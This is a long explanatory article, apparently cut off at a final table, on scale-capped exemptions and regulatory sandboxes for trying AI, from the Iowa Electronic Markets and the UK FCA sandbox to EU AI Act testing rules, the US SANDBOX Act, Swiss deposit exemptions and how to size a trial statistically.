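# Scale-Capped Exemptions and Sandboxes for Experimental AI Deployment

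## What a scale-capped exemption is

A scale-capped exemption is permission to operate outside a rule as long as the activity stays below a stated size. A regulator might let a university run an unlicensed market in which nobody stakes more than $500, or let a company try an unapproved product on a few hundred customers for a year. Financial regulators have granted such permissions for decades. Some governments now offer them to companies that want to try artificial intelligence (AI) where the ordinary rules would forbid it or make its legality unclear.

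The case for scale-capped exemptions rests on what the British scholar David Collingridge called the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have built their businesses around the technology, people depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. Thinking harder beforehand helps only partly, because some harms appear only in use. This problem is serious for AI. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, a survey of AI trial schemes by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that a model can pass its developer's internal tests and still do worse in the real world.

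A capped exemption is an attempt to get real-world evidence early, while the activity is still small enough to stop. The expected harm from a trial is roughly n × p × s, where n is the number of people exposed, p is the chance that any one of them comes to harm, and s is how bad that harm is. A cap on users limits n, and a cap on money can also limit s if money is all anyone can lose. Neither cap changes p, which is usually what the researchers want to learn. A small n also makes rare harms easy to miss. If a product injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has only about a one-in-ten chance of turning up even a single injury.

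### Four legal forms

The weakest form is the no-action letter, in which an agency's staff say they will not recommend enforcement against a described activity if it keeps to stated terms. The rule stays in force, and the activity may well break it. The standard example is a 1992 letter to the University of Iowa from staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives in the United States. Under the agency's current regulation, eCFR's *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters*, a no-action letter binds only the division that issued it. The commissioners can still bring a case, and only the named recipient may rely on the letter.

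A waiver goes further, because it is a formal decision that a named rule does not apply to a named party for a period. For instance, a regulator might release one brokerage from one filing requirement for a year. The CFTC's nearest equivalent is the exemptive letter, which lifts a specific provision and, unlike a no-action letter, binds the whole Commission. Staff can issue one only where the Commission has the power to exempt and has delegated it to them.

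A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which admitted firms test a product under supervision, for a limited time, often with some rules relaxed. It is more an organised way of granting the other legal devices than a separate one. Utah runs a sandbox for AI. Under a 2024 state law, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant a company up to two years of "regulatory mitigation", which may mean exemption from certain state rules, a limit on fines, or time to correct a breach before any penalty.

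With a statutory exemption, the legislature writes the exception into law, so everyone who meets the conditions can use it and only another law can take it away. The US exemption for swaps is an example. Swaps are private contracts in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a floating one. As the CFTC (2026) recounted in a notice on prediction markets, the agency issued a policy statement in 1989 on when it would leave swaps alone. In 1992 Congress gave it the power to exempt some swaps, and in 2000 Congress itself freed swaps between eligible parties, mainly institutional investors, from the requirement to trade on an exchange. That exemption limited who could trade but not how much. Congress brought large parts of the market onto supervised trading venues only after the 2008 financial crisis.

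### The usual conditions

The conditions vary less than the legal forms do. Most of these permissions limit size in some way: how many people may take part, how much money each may put in, how long the arrangement lasts, or what activities it covers. The Future of Privacy Forum found sandboxes with test periods from three months to two years, often with four to twenty organisations at a time. For AI, a regulator can also set a capability cap, which limits how powerful the system may be, measured directly or by a stand-in such as the amount of computing used in training.

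Many exemptions also have a research-purpose requirement, under which the participant (the firm or institution operating under the exemption) must carry on the activity to produce knowledge. Users should also be told what they are joining. When CFTC staff allowed a second university market, PredictIt, its operators promised that any advertisement would prominently describe the market as unregulated, experimental and academic. Participants usually have to report to the regulator as well. Firms in the Kenyan communications regulator's sandbox, for example, must regularly submit performance figures. The regulator also keeps the power to change or end the exemption. In the PredictIt letter, CFTC (2014), the staff reserved the right to modify, suspend or terminate the relief at their discretion.

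The permission cannot extend beyond the authority of the body that grants it. A company with a waiver from Utah's laws must still follow federal law, and California law if it does business there. CFTC staff likewise told the Iowa professors that a no-action letter did not excuse violations of state law.

### The Iowa Electronic Markets

In 1988 professors at the University of Iowa opened a small market where people traded shares in presidential candidates for real money, to test whether market prices could predict elections better than opinion polls. One type of contract paid 40 cents a share if the candidate took 40% of the two-party vote, 50 cents for 50%, and so on, so a price of 40 cents before the election was a forecast of 40%. Another type, winner-takes-all, paid $1 if the candidate won and nothing otherwise, so its price could be read as the candidate's probability of winning.

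By the end of 1991 the professors and their partners had run nine such markets, some on German, Dutch, Danish and Turkish elections, typically with about 200 traders each. They had kept the American markets inside Iowa, where the state attorney general's office had assured them that they were not breaking state law. For the 1992 presidential election they wanted to admit traders from the whole country and expected about 20 universities to join. That raised a federal question, because a share in a candidate looked much like a futures contract, and futures may generally trade only on an exchange that the CFTC has approved.

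CFTC's *No-Action Letters Concerning the University of Iowa's Iowa Electronic Markets* (2005), an index of the correspondence, dates the request to 5 December 1991 and the answer to 5 February 1992. In the answer, CFTC staff repeated the facts as the economist George Neumann had presented them. The market would have fewer than 1,000 traders, mostly students and faculty. Nobody would invest more than $500, and most would invest no more than $25. The four professors in charge would take no pay, and nobody would advertise. On those facts, the staff found that letting the market run without approval as an exchange would not be contrary to the public interest, mainly because of its academic purpose and the absence of compensation. They asked Neumann to tell them immediately if anything changed.

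The limits kept total possible losses below $500,000, since fewer than 1,000 traders could each risk up to $500. At the typical $25 each, the total was closer to $25,000. A broader letter replaced this one on 18 June 1993. According to the CFTC's *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts* (2008), the new letter extended the permission to markets on economic indicators and some exchange rates, raised the ceiling to between 1,000 and 2,000 traders in each submarket, and kept the $500 limit. In June 2026, the CFTC still described the 1993 letter as the market's operative terms. Inflation has made the $500 limit tighter, since by 2014 it took about $845 to buy what $500 had bought in 1992.

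The limit on traders is less clear because the agency has described it in different ways. In 2014 CFTC staff called it a total of 2,000 traders for any one election. In 2026 the CFTC called it a limit on how many traders can use the market at any one time. The difference could be large, so whoever writes a cap has to specify what it counts. The University of Iowa reported 7,000 accounts in the 1996 presidential markets in a later press release, *UI offers electronic stock market for New York Senate race*. If all those account holders traded on that one election, the market far exceeded a total of 2,000 but could still have stayed within a limit on simultaneous use.

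The market did well as research. The CFTC wrote in 2008 that some of Iowa's presidential contracts had arguably predicted results better than professional pollsters. The University of Iowa's *New study looks at why it's difficult to manipulate prices* (2013) reported that two researchers had tried and failed to move prices in the 2000 presidential market.

What the regulator learned is less clear. Fifteen years after the second letter, the CFTC was still asking the public whether contracts on events fell within its jurisdiction and, if so, whether to exempt them. It received comments and took no further action at that time. In one joint comment, published in *Prediction Market Petitioners Urge Cftc to "First, Do No Harm"* on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, petitioners complained that the Iowa letters had never set out the exact criteria that Iowa had to meet. Another university hoping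 for the same treatment had to guess. The petitioners also objected that $500 was too little for anyone to use the market for hedging (offsetting a real financial risk). They had a point, but the low stakes also made the experiment easy to permit, and they meant that it could show little about how a large commercial market would behave.

### The UK sandbox

The Iowa permission was a private answer to one applicant. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the United Kingdom, turned the same idea into a standing programme and called it a "regulatory sandbox", the name most countries now use. *FCA reveals plans for 'regulatory sandbox'* (Jones, 2015) reported that the Treasury had asked the FCA to look into the idea after a recommendation from the Government Office for Science. The FCA's November 2015 reply to the Treasury, *Regulatory sandbox*, proposed a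 "safe space" where businesses could test products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences".

Providing financial services without authorisation is a criminal offence (Ferguson, 2016), so a start-up had to go through authorisation before it could learn whether anyone wanted its product. The FCA's main remedy was restricted authorisation, a tailored permission for the testing phase. Firms that already had full authorisation faced a milder problem, uncertainty about how the FCA would react to something unfamiliar. The FCA could write these firms a letter promising no enforcement action. The opening announcement, reprinted by PlanetCompliance, also offered individual guidance and, in some cases, waivers.

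The sandbox opened in June 2016 and took firms in cohorts, with two six-month test periods a year. For the first cohort, the FCA received 69 applications and judged that 24 met its criteria, chiefly that the firm was ready to start testing, according to FinTech Weekly's *Is it still playtime in the sandbox?*. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* records that the FCA supported 50 firms from 146 applications across the first two cohorts, about one in three.

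Research had a smaller place in the FCA's sandbox than in Iowa. Ferguson listed the sandbox's objectives as a faster and perhaps cheaper route to market, better access to finance, more innovative products and proper safeguards for consumers, but did not include knowledge for the regulator. Christopher Woolard, the FCA's director of strategy and competition, did speak of understanding how new ideas "may work in practice", but in the context of helping firms to test them. Iowa's professors needed an exemption to answer a research question, whereas the FCA's firms needed a way to sell their products. Many AI sandboxes descend from the British model. The Future of Privacy Forum, citing a 2025 count by the Datasphere Initiative, put the number of national sandboxes with a focus on AI at 31. The European Union's AI Act also obliges member states to set up AI sandboxes.

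### The claim and how it can fail

The argument for applying scale-capped exemptions to AI is that a small, supervised exemption for research lets people study a risky use while keeping the harm tolerable. This is harder with AI than it was with the Iowa election market. The traders there could lose only what they had put in, they had chosen to take part, and everyone found out on election night whether the prices had been right. None of these conditions fully holds for an AI system that gives medical advice or drives a car.

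The public can learn nothing from a scale-capped exemption. The trial may be too small to reveal the harm that matters, or nobody may have decided in advance what result would count against the product. The firm may also keep the findings to itself, even though the public carried a risk during the trial.

An exempted activity can also grow past its terms. A popular product attracts more users than the cap allows, and a participant that earns money from each user has little reason to turn any away. Often the regulator knows only what the participant reports. Pressure to raise the cap can begin even before launch. PredictIt's founders modeled it on the Iowa Electronic Markets but asked for limits of 5,000 traders per contract and stakes of $850. CFTC staff agreed, reasoning that a bigger market would predict more accurately.

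The hardest failure to prevent is harm to outsiders, because a limit on users or stakes mainly protects the users. CFTC staff did consider outsiders in 2014, when they reasoned that a market with such low limits could not compromise the integrity of elections as a much larger one might. That reasoning applies only where the danger to outsiders grows with the size of the activity. A single driverless car can still kill a pedestrian who never agreed to take part, and a single user of an AI model that can break into computer systems may be able to harm thousands.

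## Choosing the legal form and deciding which rules are lifted

Suppose a bank wants to try an AI model that predicts loan defaults well but whose refusals the bank cannot explain. American lenders must give rejected applicants their reasons. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has asked the federal government to relax that duty because it limits the use of models that are hard to interpret, as Kraus reported in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (2026). A regulator could allow a trial by lifting only the duty to give reasons, leaving the bank bound by the ban on racial discrimination.

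The regulator would then need a legal act that can lift that duty. An agency can usually waive its own regulation, but it cannot waive a statute unless Congress has given it that power. Here, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself also entitles rejected applicants to reasons. The regulator must also choose whether to exempt only this bank or any bank that meets the same conditions. Others, such as a state attorney general or an applicant who thinks the model discriminated, may still be free to act against the bank.

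### Comparing the legal forms

| Form | Legal force | Speed | Who can use it | Injured users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-action letter | Staff promise not to recommend enforcement, and the rule still applies | Weeks or months | The named recipient | Can sue as before |
| Waiver | The rule stops applying for a period | Months | The named party, or a class if the agency allows it | May lose claims that rest on the waived rule |
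| Regulatory sandbox | Depends on the device used inside it | Months, often with fixed application rounds | Applicants who pass selection | Depends on the scheme |
| Statutory exemption | The law itself changes | Years | Everyone who meets the conditions | Whatever the legislature decides |

The stronger forms take longer. CFTC staff answered the University of Iowa in two months, but Congress did not write an exemption for swaps until 2000, eleven years after the agency's first policy statement on them. The stronger forms are also harder to undo, which matters if the product proves dangerous. For a first trial, a weak permission that the regulator can end quickly is usually better, though a company that has to build a factory or hire hundreds of people will reasonably want something firmer.

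The choice of form also affects, sometimes unintentionally, whether people who are harmed can sue. Where the law lets people sue over the breach of a rule, a waiver may remove that claim because there is no longer a breach. A no-action letter does not have this effect, because the activity remains a breach. A regulator who prefers a waiver can prevent this by stating in the waiver that private claims survive.

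### The EU's AI sandboxes

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Their providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and arrange human oversight. In most cases, though, a provider checks its own compliance and needs no authorisation before selling. For firms in the British financial sandbox, the main obstacle was authorisation itself. An EU sandbox therefore has less to lift than the British one, and much of what it offers is advice.

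Under Article 57 of the AI Act (as amended in 2026 and reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*), the company and a national authority agree a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The authority supervises the work and explains how to meet the Act's requirements. If a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights appears, the company must mitigate it, and the authority can suspend or end the test if no effective mitigation is possible. Afterwards the authority writes an exit report, which the bodies that check compliance must take "positively into account".

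A participant that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine under the AI Act. The protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them took an active part in supervision and gave guidance on compliance. For instance, if the bank's model were in a sandbox and the data protection authority had advised on it, the bank could not receive a data protection fine either.

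This protection has little effect under the Act itself, because most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems begin only when a provider sells the system or puts it into service, and a sandbox project comes before that. The protection would matter more under data protection law, which applies as soon as a company processes personal data, even in a laboratory, but its legal basis there is less secure. The amended Act, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provides that it does not affect the EU's general data protection law except through two named articles, and Article 57 is not one of them. A data protection authority could therefore argue that it can still impose fines.

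Article 59, one of the two named articles, does relax a rule by letting sandbox participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The AI system must serve a substantial public interest in a field such as public health, transport or energy. The participant must need the data to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, be unable to meet them with anonymous or synthetic data, and protect the people whose data it uses. The exemption might cover a hospital's old scans, but it would not cover personal data reused for a retailer's marketing model.

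Article 57 sets no maximum length for a sandbox project. Article 58 requires the period to suit the project's complexity and scale, and allows the national authority to extend it (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 58*).

The Act leaves liability for damage in place. If a system in the sandbox injures a third party, the provider must pay whatever EU and national liability law requires, even if it followed every instruction. Some legal scholars object that this will deter developers from joining. The objection has some force for a small company, but without liability the injured person would have to bear the loss from someone else's experiment. Liability also gives the company a reason to make the product safer, which a cap on users does not.

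A right to compensation can be worth little in practice. Where liability depends on fault, a company may argue that it took reasonable care by following a plan the authority had approved. A start-up may also be unable to pay. Compulsory insurance would help with the second problem, and a compensation fund that paid without proof of fault could help with both, but Article 57 requires neither.

### Testing on real people outside a sandbox

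The Act's more substantial exemption is Article 60, which lets providers test high-risk systems on real people outside any sandbox before completing the usual compliance assessment. The Act treats this testing as happening before the product reaches the market, so most of the duties attached to selling it do not yet apply. The Act's separate research exemption does not cover this kind of testing. Practices that the Act bans outright remain banned.

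*Article 60* of the EU AI Act lists the conditions. The provider must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A test can last six months. To extend it by another six, the provider only has to notify the authority and explain why it needs more time. The provider must report serious incidents and either fix the cause immediately or stop the test. As in a sandbox, it remains liable for damage.

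Participants must give informed consent. Under Article 61, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, the provider must first explain the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the provider to delete their data. The police can test without consent when asking for it would make the test impossible, but only if the test does not harm the people involved and the data is deleted afterwards.

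Article 60 does not limit the number of people in a test, although the testing plan has to define the population. Instead, it requires that the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions can be reversed or disregarded. For the bank's model, that might mean a loan officer reconsiders every refusal. This condition is sensible for decisions such as loan refusals, since it limits how bad the harm can be as well as how many people suffer it, but it suits a moving vehicle much less well.

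The 2026 amendments extended real-world testing to AI in regulated products. Medical devices now fall under Article 60. A new Article 60a lets member states write their own testing frameworks for products that have their own safety laws, such as vehicles and aircraft. These frameworks must include most of the conditions in Article 60, including consent, incident reporting and liability, but they need not require reversibility. They must still ensure "a high level of protection" for health and safety, so each country is left to decide what will replace the reversibility condition.

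### The deadline and the number of sandboxes

The Act originally gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to have an AI sandbox running, alone or jointly with others. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved that deadline to 2 August 2027. It also allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to open its own sandbox for systems the Office supervises, such as a chatbot made by the same company as the underlying model.

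Most countries needed the extra year. When the EU's institutions provisionally agreed the delay in May 2026, only one of the 27 member states had an operational sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Marcelin's research note for the European Parliament, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, identifies it as Spain's, which opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. The note also cites a count from August 2025, when five other countries were setting up sandboxes, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans.

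Other counts are higher because they include different things. *Unlocking Innovation*, an article on the trade site HealthManagement.org, also counted Denmark, but the Danish sandbox mainly concerns data protection. IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025), an overview by an association of privacy professionals, said that many member states had already set up sandboxes. The lower figure is more credible for sandboxes that test compliance with the AI Act.

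Marcelin also warned that uneven resources could lead companies to choose the least demanding sandbox. Article 58 may strengthen that incentive, because participation in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effects in every member state, so a company could use the result from a lenient sandbox across the Union.

EU governments have since agreed common principles for sandboxes of all kinds. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported the agreement on 4 December, along with the Council's statement that sandboxes may involve temporary exemptions. The Commission had proposed the text in September as a recommendation. Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) described it as non-binding, but also as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. A recommendation cannot lift a rule by itself,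 so any exemption will still need a basis in EU or national law.

### The SANDBOX Act

The SANDBOX Act, a US Senate bill, would offer companies much broader relief. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee, which he chairs. It had not become law by February 2026, the date of the full-text copy in AGORA's database entry, *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025).

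A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, naming each federal rule it wanted lifted and explaining the risks. The office would pass the application to the agencies responsible for those rules. Each agency would have 90 days to approve or refuse, with one possible extension of 30 days. If an agency missed the deadline, the office would presume that it did not object. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the office's director, who could grant the waiver anyway. The office could also request waivers itself. As Kraus pointed out, it could then appeal a refusal and decide its own appeal.

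The bill's waivers could cover almost any federal regulation or guidance document, including regulations that Congress ordered an agency to write. They could not lift statutes or state laws, and consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages. So a waiver could free the bank from a regulation about explaining credit refusals, but the bank would still have to explain them under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

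Each waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and could not fix the breach. The bill refers to testing "on a limited basis" but sets no maximum number of users. Companies would only have to report how many users they had, although an agency could ask for a cap in the written agreement that each company must sign.

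Companies would have to report harm to consumers within 72 hours of the incident, which works for a crash but not for harm that comes to light slowly. If the bank's model wrongly rejected applicants for six months before anyone noticed, the deadline would already have passed for nearly all the rejections. The bank might not have to report them as economic damage anyway. The bill defines the risk of such damage as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer", and being denied a loan does not obviously fit that definition.

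Cruz has defended the bill mainly by arguing that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI and that new tools, such as AI diagnosis for stroke patients, could save lives. He has also argued that light regulation helped the early internet grow. As Kraus noted, these are arguments for deregulating AI in general, and they do not show that temporary waivers are the right way to do it. Kraus made a better argument for the bill, which is that some old rules do not fit AI. For example, many transport regulations assume that a vehicle has a human driver.

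Critics say the bill would leave consumers exposed to AI risks, and their best evidence is the appeal process. The White House office could grant a waiver that an agency familiar with the product's dangers had refused, and the programme's four stated purposes all concern AI development, jobs or economic growth. An appeal has some merit, because an agency may refuse too often if it is blamed for accidents but not for delays. An appeal to an independent panel would address that problem without giving the decision to the office that runs the programme.

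The waivers could also lead to permanent changes. Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. Congress could approve the changes by simple majority, without risking a Senate filibuster. A small trial can easily miss a rare harm, so Congress might repeal a rule for everyone because of a clean record that is only weak evidence of safety. Kraus was concerned instead that the bill does nothing to favour adapting old rules over abolishing them, even though driverless cars arguably need new safety standards.

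### Texas, the UK and the limits of a state waiver

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, created a sandbox under the state's Department of Information Resources. A company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without a state licence it would otherwise need, and during that time neither the attorney general nor a state agency can punish it for breaking a waived rule. The company needs approval from the department and from any agency whose rules are involved, and must report every quarter. The Act's own prohibitions, such as the ban on AI designed to encourage self-harm, still apply.

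In October 2025, the UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab that would temporarily relax or switch off particular regulations for supervised AI trials in several sectors. The government asked for views on whether it or the existing regulators should run the lab, and proposed that some protections, including fundamental rights and workers' rights, could not be relaxed. The lab could lift a wider range of rules than the Texas sandbox because Parliament can authorise exceptions to any of its own statutes, while Texas can waive only state law.

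A state waiver cannot lift federal rules, because the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law binding in every state regardless of state law. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the federal government could enforce its cannabis ban against patients who used home-grown cannabis for medical purposes, even though California allowed it. Similarly, Texas, or Utah under its mitigation agreements, can promise not to enforce its own licensing rules against an AI medical service. But if the software also counts as a medical device under federal law, the US Food and Drug Administration can still take it off the market.

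A federal waiver under the SANDBOX Act would have the opposite gap because it would not lift state rules. A company whose product fell under both federal and state rules would need two waivers, so the bill requires the White House office to accept joint applications. National authorities in Europe similarly cannot waive EU law. The French data protection authority calls its scheme a "sandbox" rather than a "regulatory sandbox" because taking part removes no legal constraints.

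### Choosing who gets in

A regulator that picks participants one by one can be accused of favouritism. The FCA, for example, rejected most applicants to its first cohort. A place can be worth a lot of money, and Marcelin cites studies suggesting that financial sandboxes have increased venture investment. In the EU, participants also get free guidance on legal rules that their competitors must work out at their own expense, and an exit report that may speed up approval.

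Fair procedures reduce the problem. Article 58 requires transparent selection criteria and a decision within three months, and small companies can normally take part for free. But officials have a lot of discretion in applying criteria such as "innovative", and a well-connected company will usually know better than a newcomer what those officials want to hear.

An alternative is a general exemption that any company can use without applying, as long as it meets published conditions. This treats competitors equally and requires little work from the regulator, but nobody checks beforehand whether a company has a workable safety plan, and the regulator may not know who is relying on the exemption until something goes wrong. A general exemption also undermines the cap. If each company may have 1,000 users and 300 companies use the exemption, 300,000 people can be exposed without any company exceeding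 its limit.

Some schemes fall between the two. Under the SANDBOX Act, the White House office would have to publish the terms of any waiver it obtained on its own initiative, and any company could then apply to use that waiver by signing an agreement. Article 60 is also fairly open, since any provider can submit a testing plan. In both cases, however, the company benefits if the regulator doesn't respond. A European test can normally go ahead after 30 days, and an American agency would lose its chance to object after 90 days unless it had asked for an extension. An understaffed authority could therefore end up approving tests without reading the proposals.

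For most AI trials, the fairest arrangement would be for the regulator to vet the first company closely, publish the terms it received, and admit others on the same terms after a short check, up to a cap on total users. Where a single failure could kill a bystander, the regulator should vet every company closely, even if that means admitting only a few.

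## Setting the cap and the size of the trial

A regulator setting a cap must first decide what to limit. Suppose a group of clinics wants an AI system to renew prescriptions without a doctor's signature. The regulator could limit the number of patients, the number of renewals, the length of the trial, the clinics that take part or the drugs the system may renew. These limits guard against different harms, and most trials need more than one.

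### What each cap limits

A cap on users limits how many people the product can hurt directly, but not how much each of them uses it. A thousand patients who renew one prescription a year run much less risk than a thousand who renew five every month. The gap is wider with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, because a single user can run hundreds of copies at once. A cap on the activity that causes the harm, such as renewals for the clinics or miles for a driverless car, is usually better.

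A cap on money per user limits how much one person can lose, as the $500 limit did in Iowa. It works only if money is all that a person can lose and nobody can open a second account. It also doesn't limit total losses, since a million users with $500 each could lose $500 million.

A cap on total money has the opposite gap. It protects the wider economy, but ten people could still lose their life savings.

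A time limit makes the company ask for permission to continue, so the regulator does not have to find a reason to stop it. But a product can grow from a hundred users to a million within six months, and some harms take longer than the trial to appear. Six months is the standard length of a test under the EU's AI Act, while a borrower may default two years after getting a loan. A six-month test of a lending model would therefore end before anyone knew whether the model had chosen the right borrowers.

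Confining a trial to one town limits the number of bystanders and lets the local police and hospitals prepare. But the results may not apply elsewhere. A car that drives well on the wide, dry streets of Phoenix may fail in snow. Geographic limits also do little to contain software that people can reach from anywhere.

Limits on permitted tasks mainly reduce how bad the harm can be. The clinics' system, for example, might be allowed to renew prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets but not for opioids. Such a limit is easy to enforce on a system built for one job but hard on a general chatbot, which users can ask about anything. A regulator may therefore prefer a capability cap for general systems.

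### Switzerland's million-franc exemption

In Switzerland, a company that takes deposits from more than 20 people, or advertises for them, normally needs a banking licence. Since August 2017, companies have been able to take up to CHF 1 million without authorisation, according to *Unauthorised activities*, a guide from the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA. They don't have to apply for this exemption. FINMA does not supervise these companies, and no protection scheme covers their customers' deposits.

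The Swiss call this exemption a sandbox. To use it, a company must warn depositors in writing, before they pay, that FINMA does not supervise the company, according to Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025*, a guide for lawyers. The company also may not do "interest margin business", which means borrowing from depositors at one rate and lending at a higher one. Once its deposits pass CHF 1 million, it has ten days to tell FINMA and must then apply for a licence. Since 2019, Switzerland has offered a lighter licence to companies that hold up to CHF 100 million.

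FINMA's draft guidance, *Publikumseinlagen bei Nichtbanken* (2017), stated that a company's debts to its customers could never exceed the one-million cap, even while it was preparing a licence application. After a consultation, FINMA (2017) let companies keep the excess during the periods for reporting and applying. Exceeding the cap therefore triggers the requirement to apply for a licence. The change was reasonable, because a company that had to hand money back as soon as it became popular might collapse, but it also means that an unlicensed company can lawfully exceed the cap for a while.

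The cap applies to what a company owes at any one moment, not to the total that passes through its accounts. A payment company that took in CHF 1 million every working day and paid it all out by evening would move about CHF 250 million a year without exceeding the cap.

The same million in deposits can also carry more risk for depositors now than under the original rules. FINMA (2017) described those rules as barring companies from investing the deposits or paying interest on them. In 2019 the government narrowed this ban to interest-margin business, according to extracts from the rules published by moneytoday.ch. A company is more likely to lose money it has invested than money sitting in an account.

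The main evidence of misuse comes from the Swiss government. In an evaluation of its financial-technology rules, the Bundesrat (2022) found that some companies had arranged their business to avoid ever needing a licence. They combined the sandbox with three other exemptions, for money passed on within 60 days, balances of up to CHF 3,000 per customer, and deposits guaranteed by a licensed bank. A gift-card company with 10,000 customers holding CHF 3,000 each could owe CHF 30 million under the small-balance exemption alone, and take another CHF 1 million in the sandbox. Three years later, the finance department wrote in *Änderung des Finanzinstitutsgesetzes (Zahlungsmittelinstitute und Krypto-Institute)* (EFD, 2025) that companies often combined the exemptions.

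This is legal, but the sandbox was meant to let companies test a business before applying for a licence. By mid-2022 only four companies had obtained the lighter licence, and one of them had gone bankrupt. Few of the experiments may have succeeded, but the Bundesrat attributed the low number to the exemptions, which let many businesses operate without the licence they would otherwise have needed.

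Some companies do not seem to be testing a financial service at all. The Swiss asset managers' association, VSV, wrote in a submission to the government, *Vernehmlassung* (2026), that new companies in general use the sandbox to raise capital, and that it is no longer an exception. The association has an interest, since it wants the sandbox written into the Banking Act, but it meant the remark as praise, so it had no reason to exaggerate how far companies had moved away from testing. Using the sandbox this way broke no rule, because the government chose not to define what counts as innovative.

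Nobody knows how large the sandbox is, because companies in it do not have to tell any authority what they are doing. The International Monetary Fund criticised this lack of data in 2019. The Bundesrat did not report fraud or heavy losses among these companies, but small losses could easily go unnoticed.

Digitale Gesellschaft's *Vernehmlassungsantwort FINIG* (2026), a submission by a digital-rights group, defended the exemption, arguing that the million-franc limit prevents any risk to the financial system and that the sandbox has helped public-interest projects that could not afford lawyers. The group read the government's proposed new law as abolishing the sandbox, although the EFD had said it would review the exemptions later. The group is right that one company's loss of CHF 1 million could not destabilize the Swiss financial system, but the combined losses of all the companies might,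 and no authority knows how many there are. A short compulsory registration form would let the authorities count them without making companies wait for approval.

### Expected harm

To decide how low a cap should be, a regulator can start with the expected harm, which is the number of users (N) times the harm rate (p) times the average loss per harm (L). If 1,000 patients use the prescription system, one in 500 is harmed and the average loss is $5,000, the expected harm is 1,000 × 0.002 × $5,000, or $10,000.

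The regulator can also work backwards from the expected harm it will accept, H, to a cap on users of H ÷ (p × L). Nobody knows p before the trial, so the regulator has to use a pessimistic guess. If it guesses that one patient in 100 might come to harm and will accept $10,000 of expected harm, it should cap the trial at 200 patients.

The formula gives an average, which can mislead when one fault affects every user at once. Suppose two products each have 1,000 users, and each user has a 1% chance of being harmed. The first product harms users independently, so about ten are harmed, and almost never more than 20. With the second, a software update has a 1% chance of containing an error that harms everyone. The expected number is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. AI products can easily resemble the second case, because all their users usually depend on the same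 model.

Medicine has had disasters of this kind too. In London in 2006, six volunteers received an experimental antibody called TGN1412 in quick succession, and all six suffered organ failure. European regulators later advised researchers to give a risky new drug to one person first and wait before treating the next. An AI company can similarly send each update to a few users and wait a week before sending it to the rest.

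The formula also fails for harm to third parties, because N counts only users. A driverless taxi with 50 registered passengers may pass thousands of pedestrians in a week. The regulator can add a second term for bystanders, with its own number of people, harm rate and loss. But it will rarely know how many bystanders there are, so a limit on miles or hours is more practical.

The formula is least useful for rare catastrophes. Suppose each of 1,000 users has a one in 10 million chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million, which a large company could pay for, but the actual damage will almost certainly be either nothing or $100 billion, which no company in the trial could pay for. The probability is also little more than a guess, and if it is ten times too low, the expected harm is too. Halving the number of users would halve the chance of the catastrophe but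 leave its size the same. In such cases the regulator should ask how much damage the worst single failure could do, and refuse the trial if that damage would be intolerable, however few users there are.

### How many cases a trial needs

A cap also limits how much anyone can learn. Suppose the prescription system handles n renewals and no patient comes to harm. If the true harm rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the highest harm rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time:

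(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If nothing goes wrong in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

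After 250 cases without harm, the harm rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or one patient in 83. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the trial would need about 30,000 cases without harm.

| Cases | Upper bound if no harm occurs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 harm at least once | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 harm at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% | 2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% | 12% |
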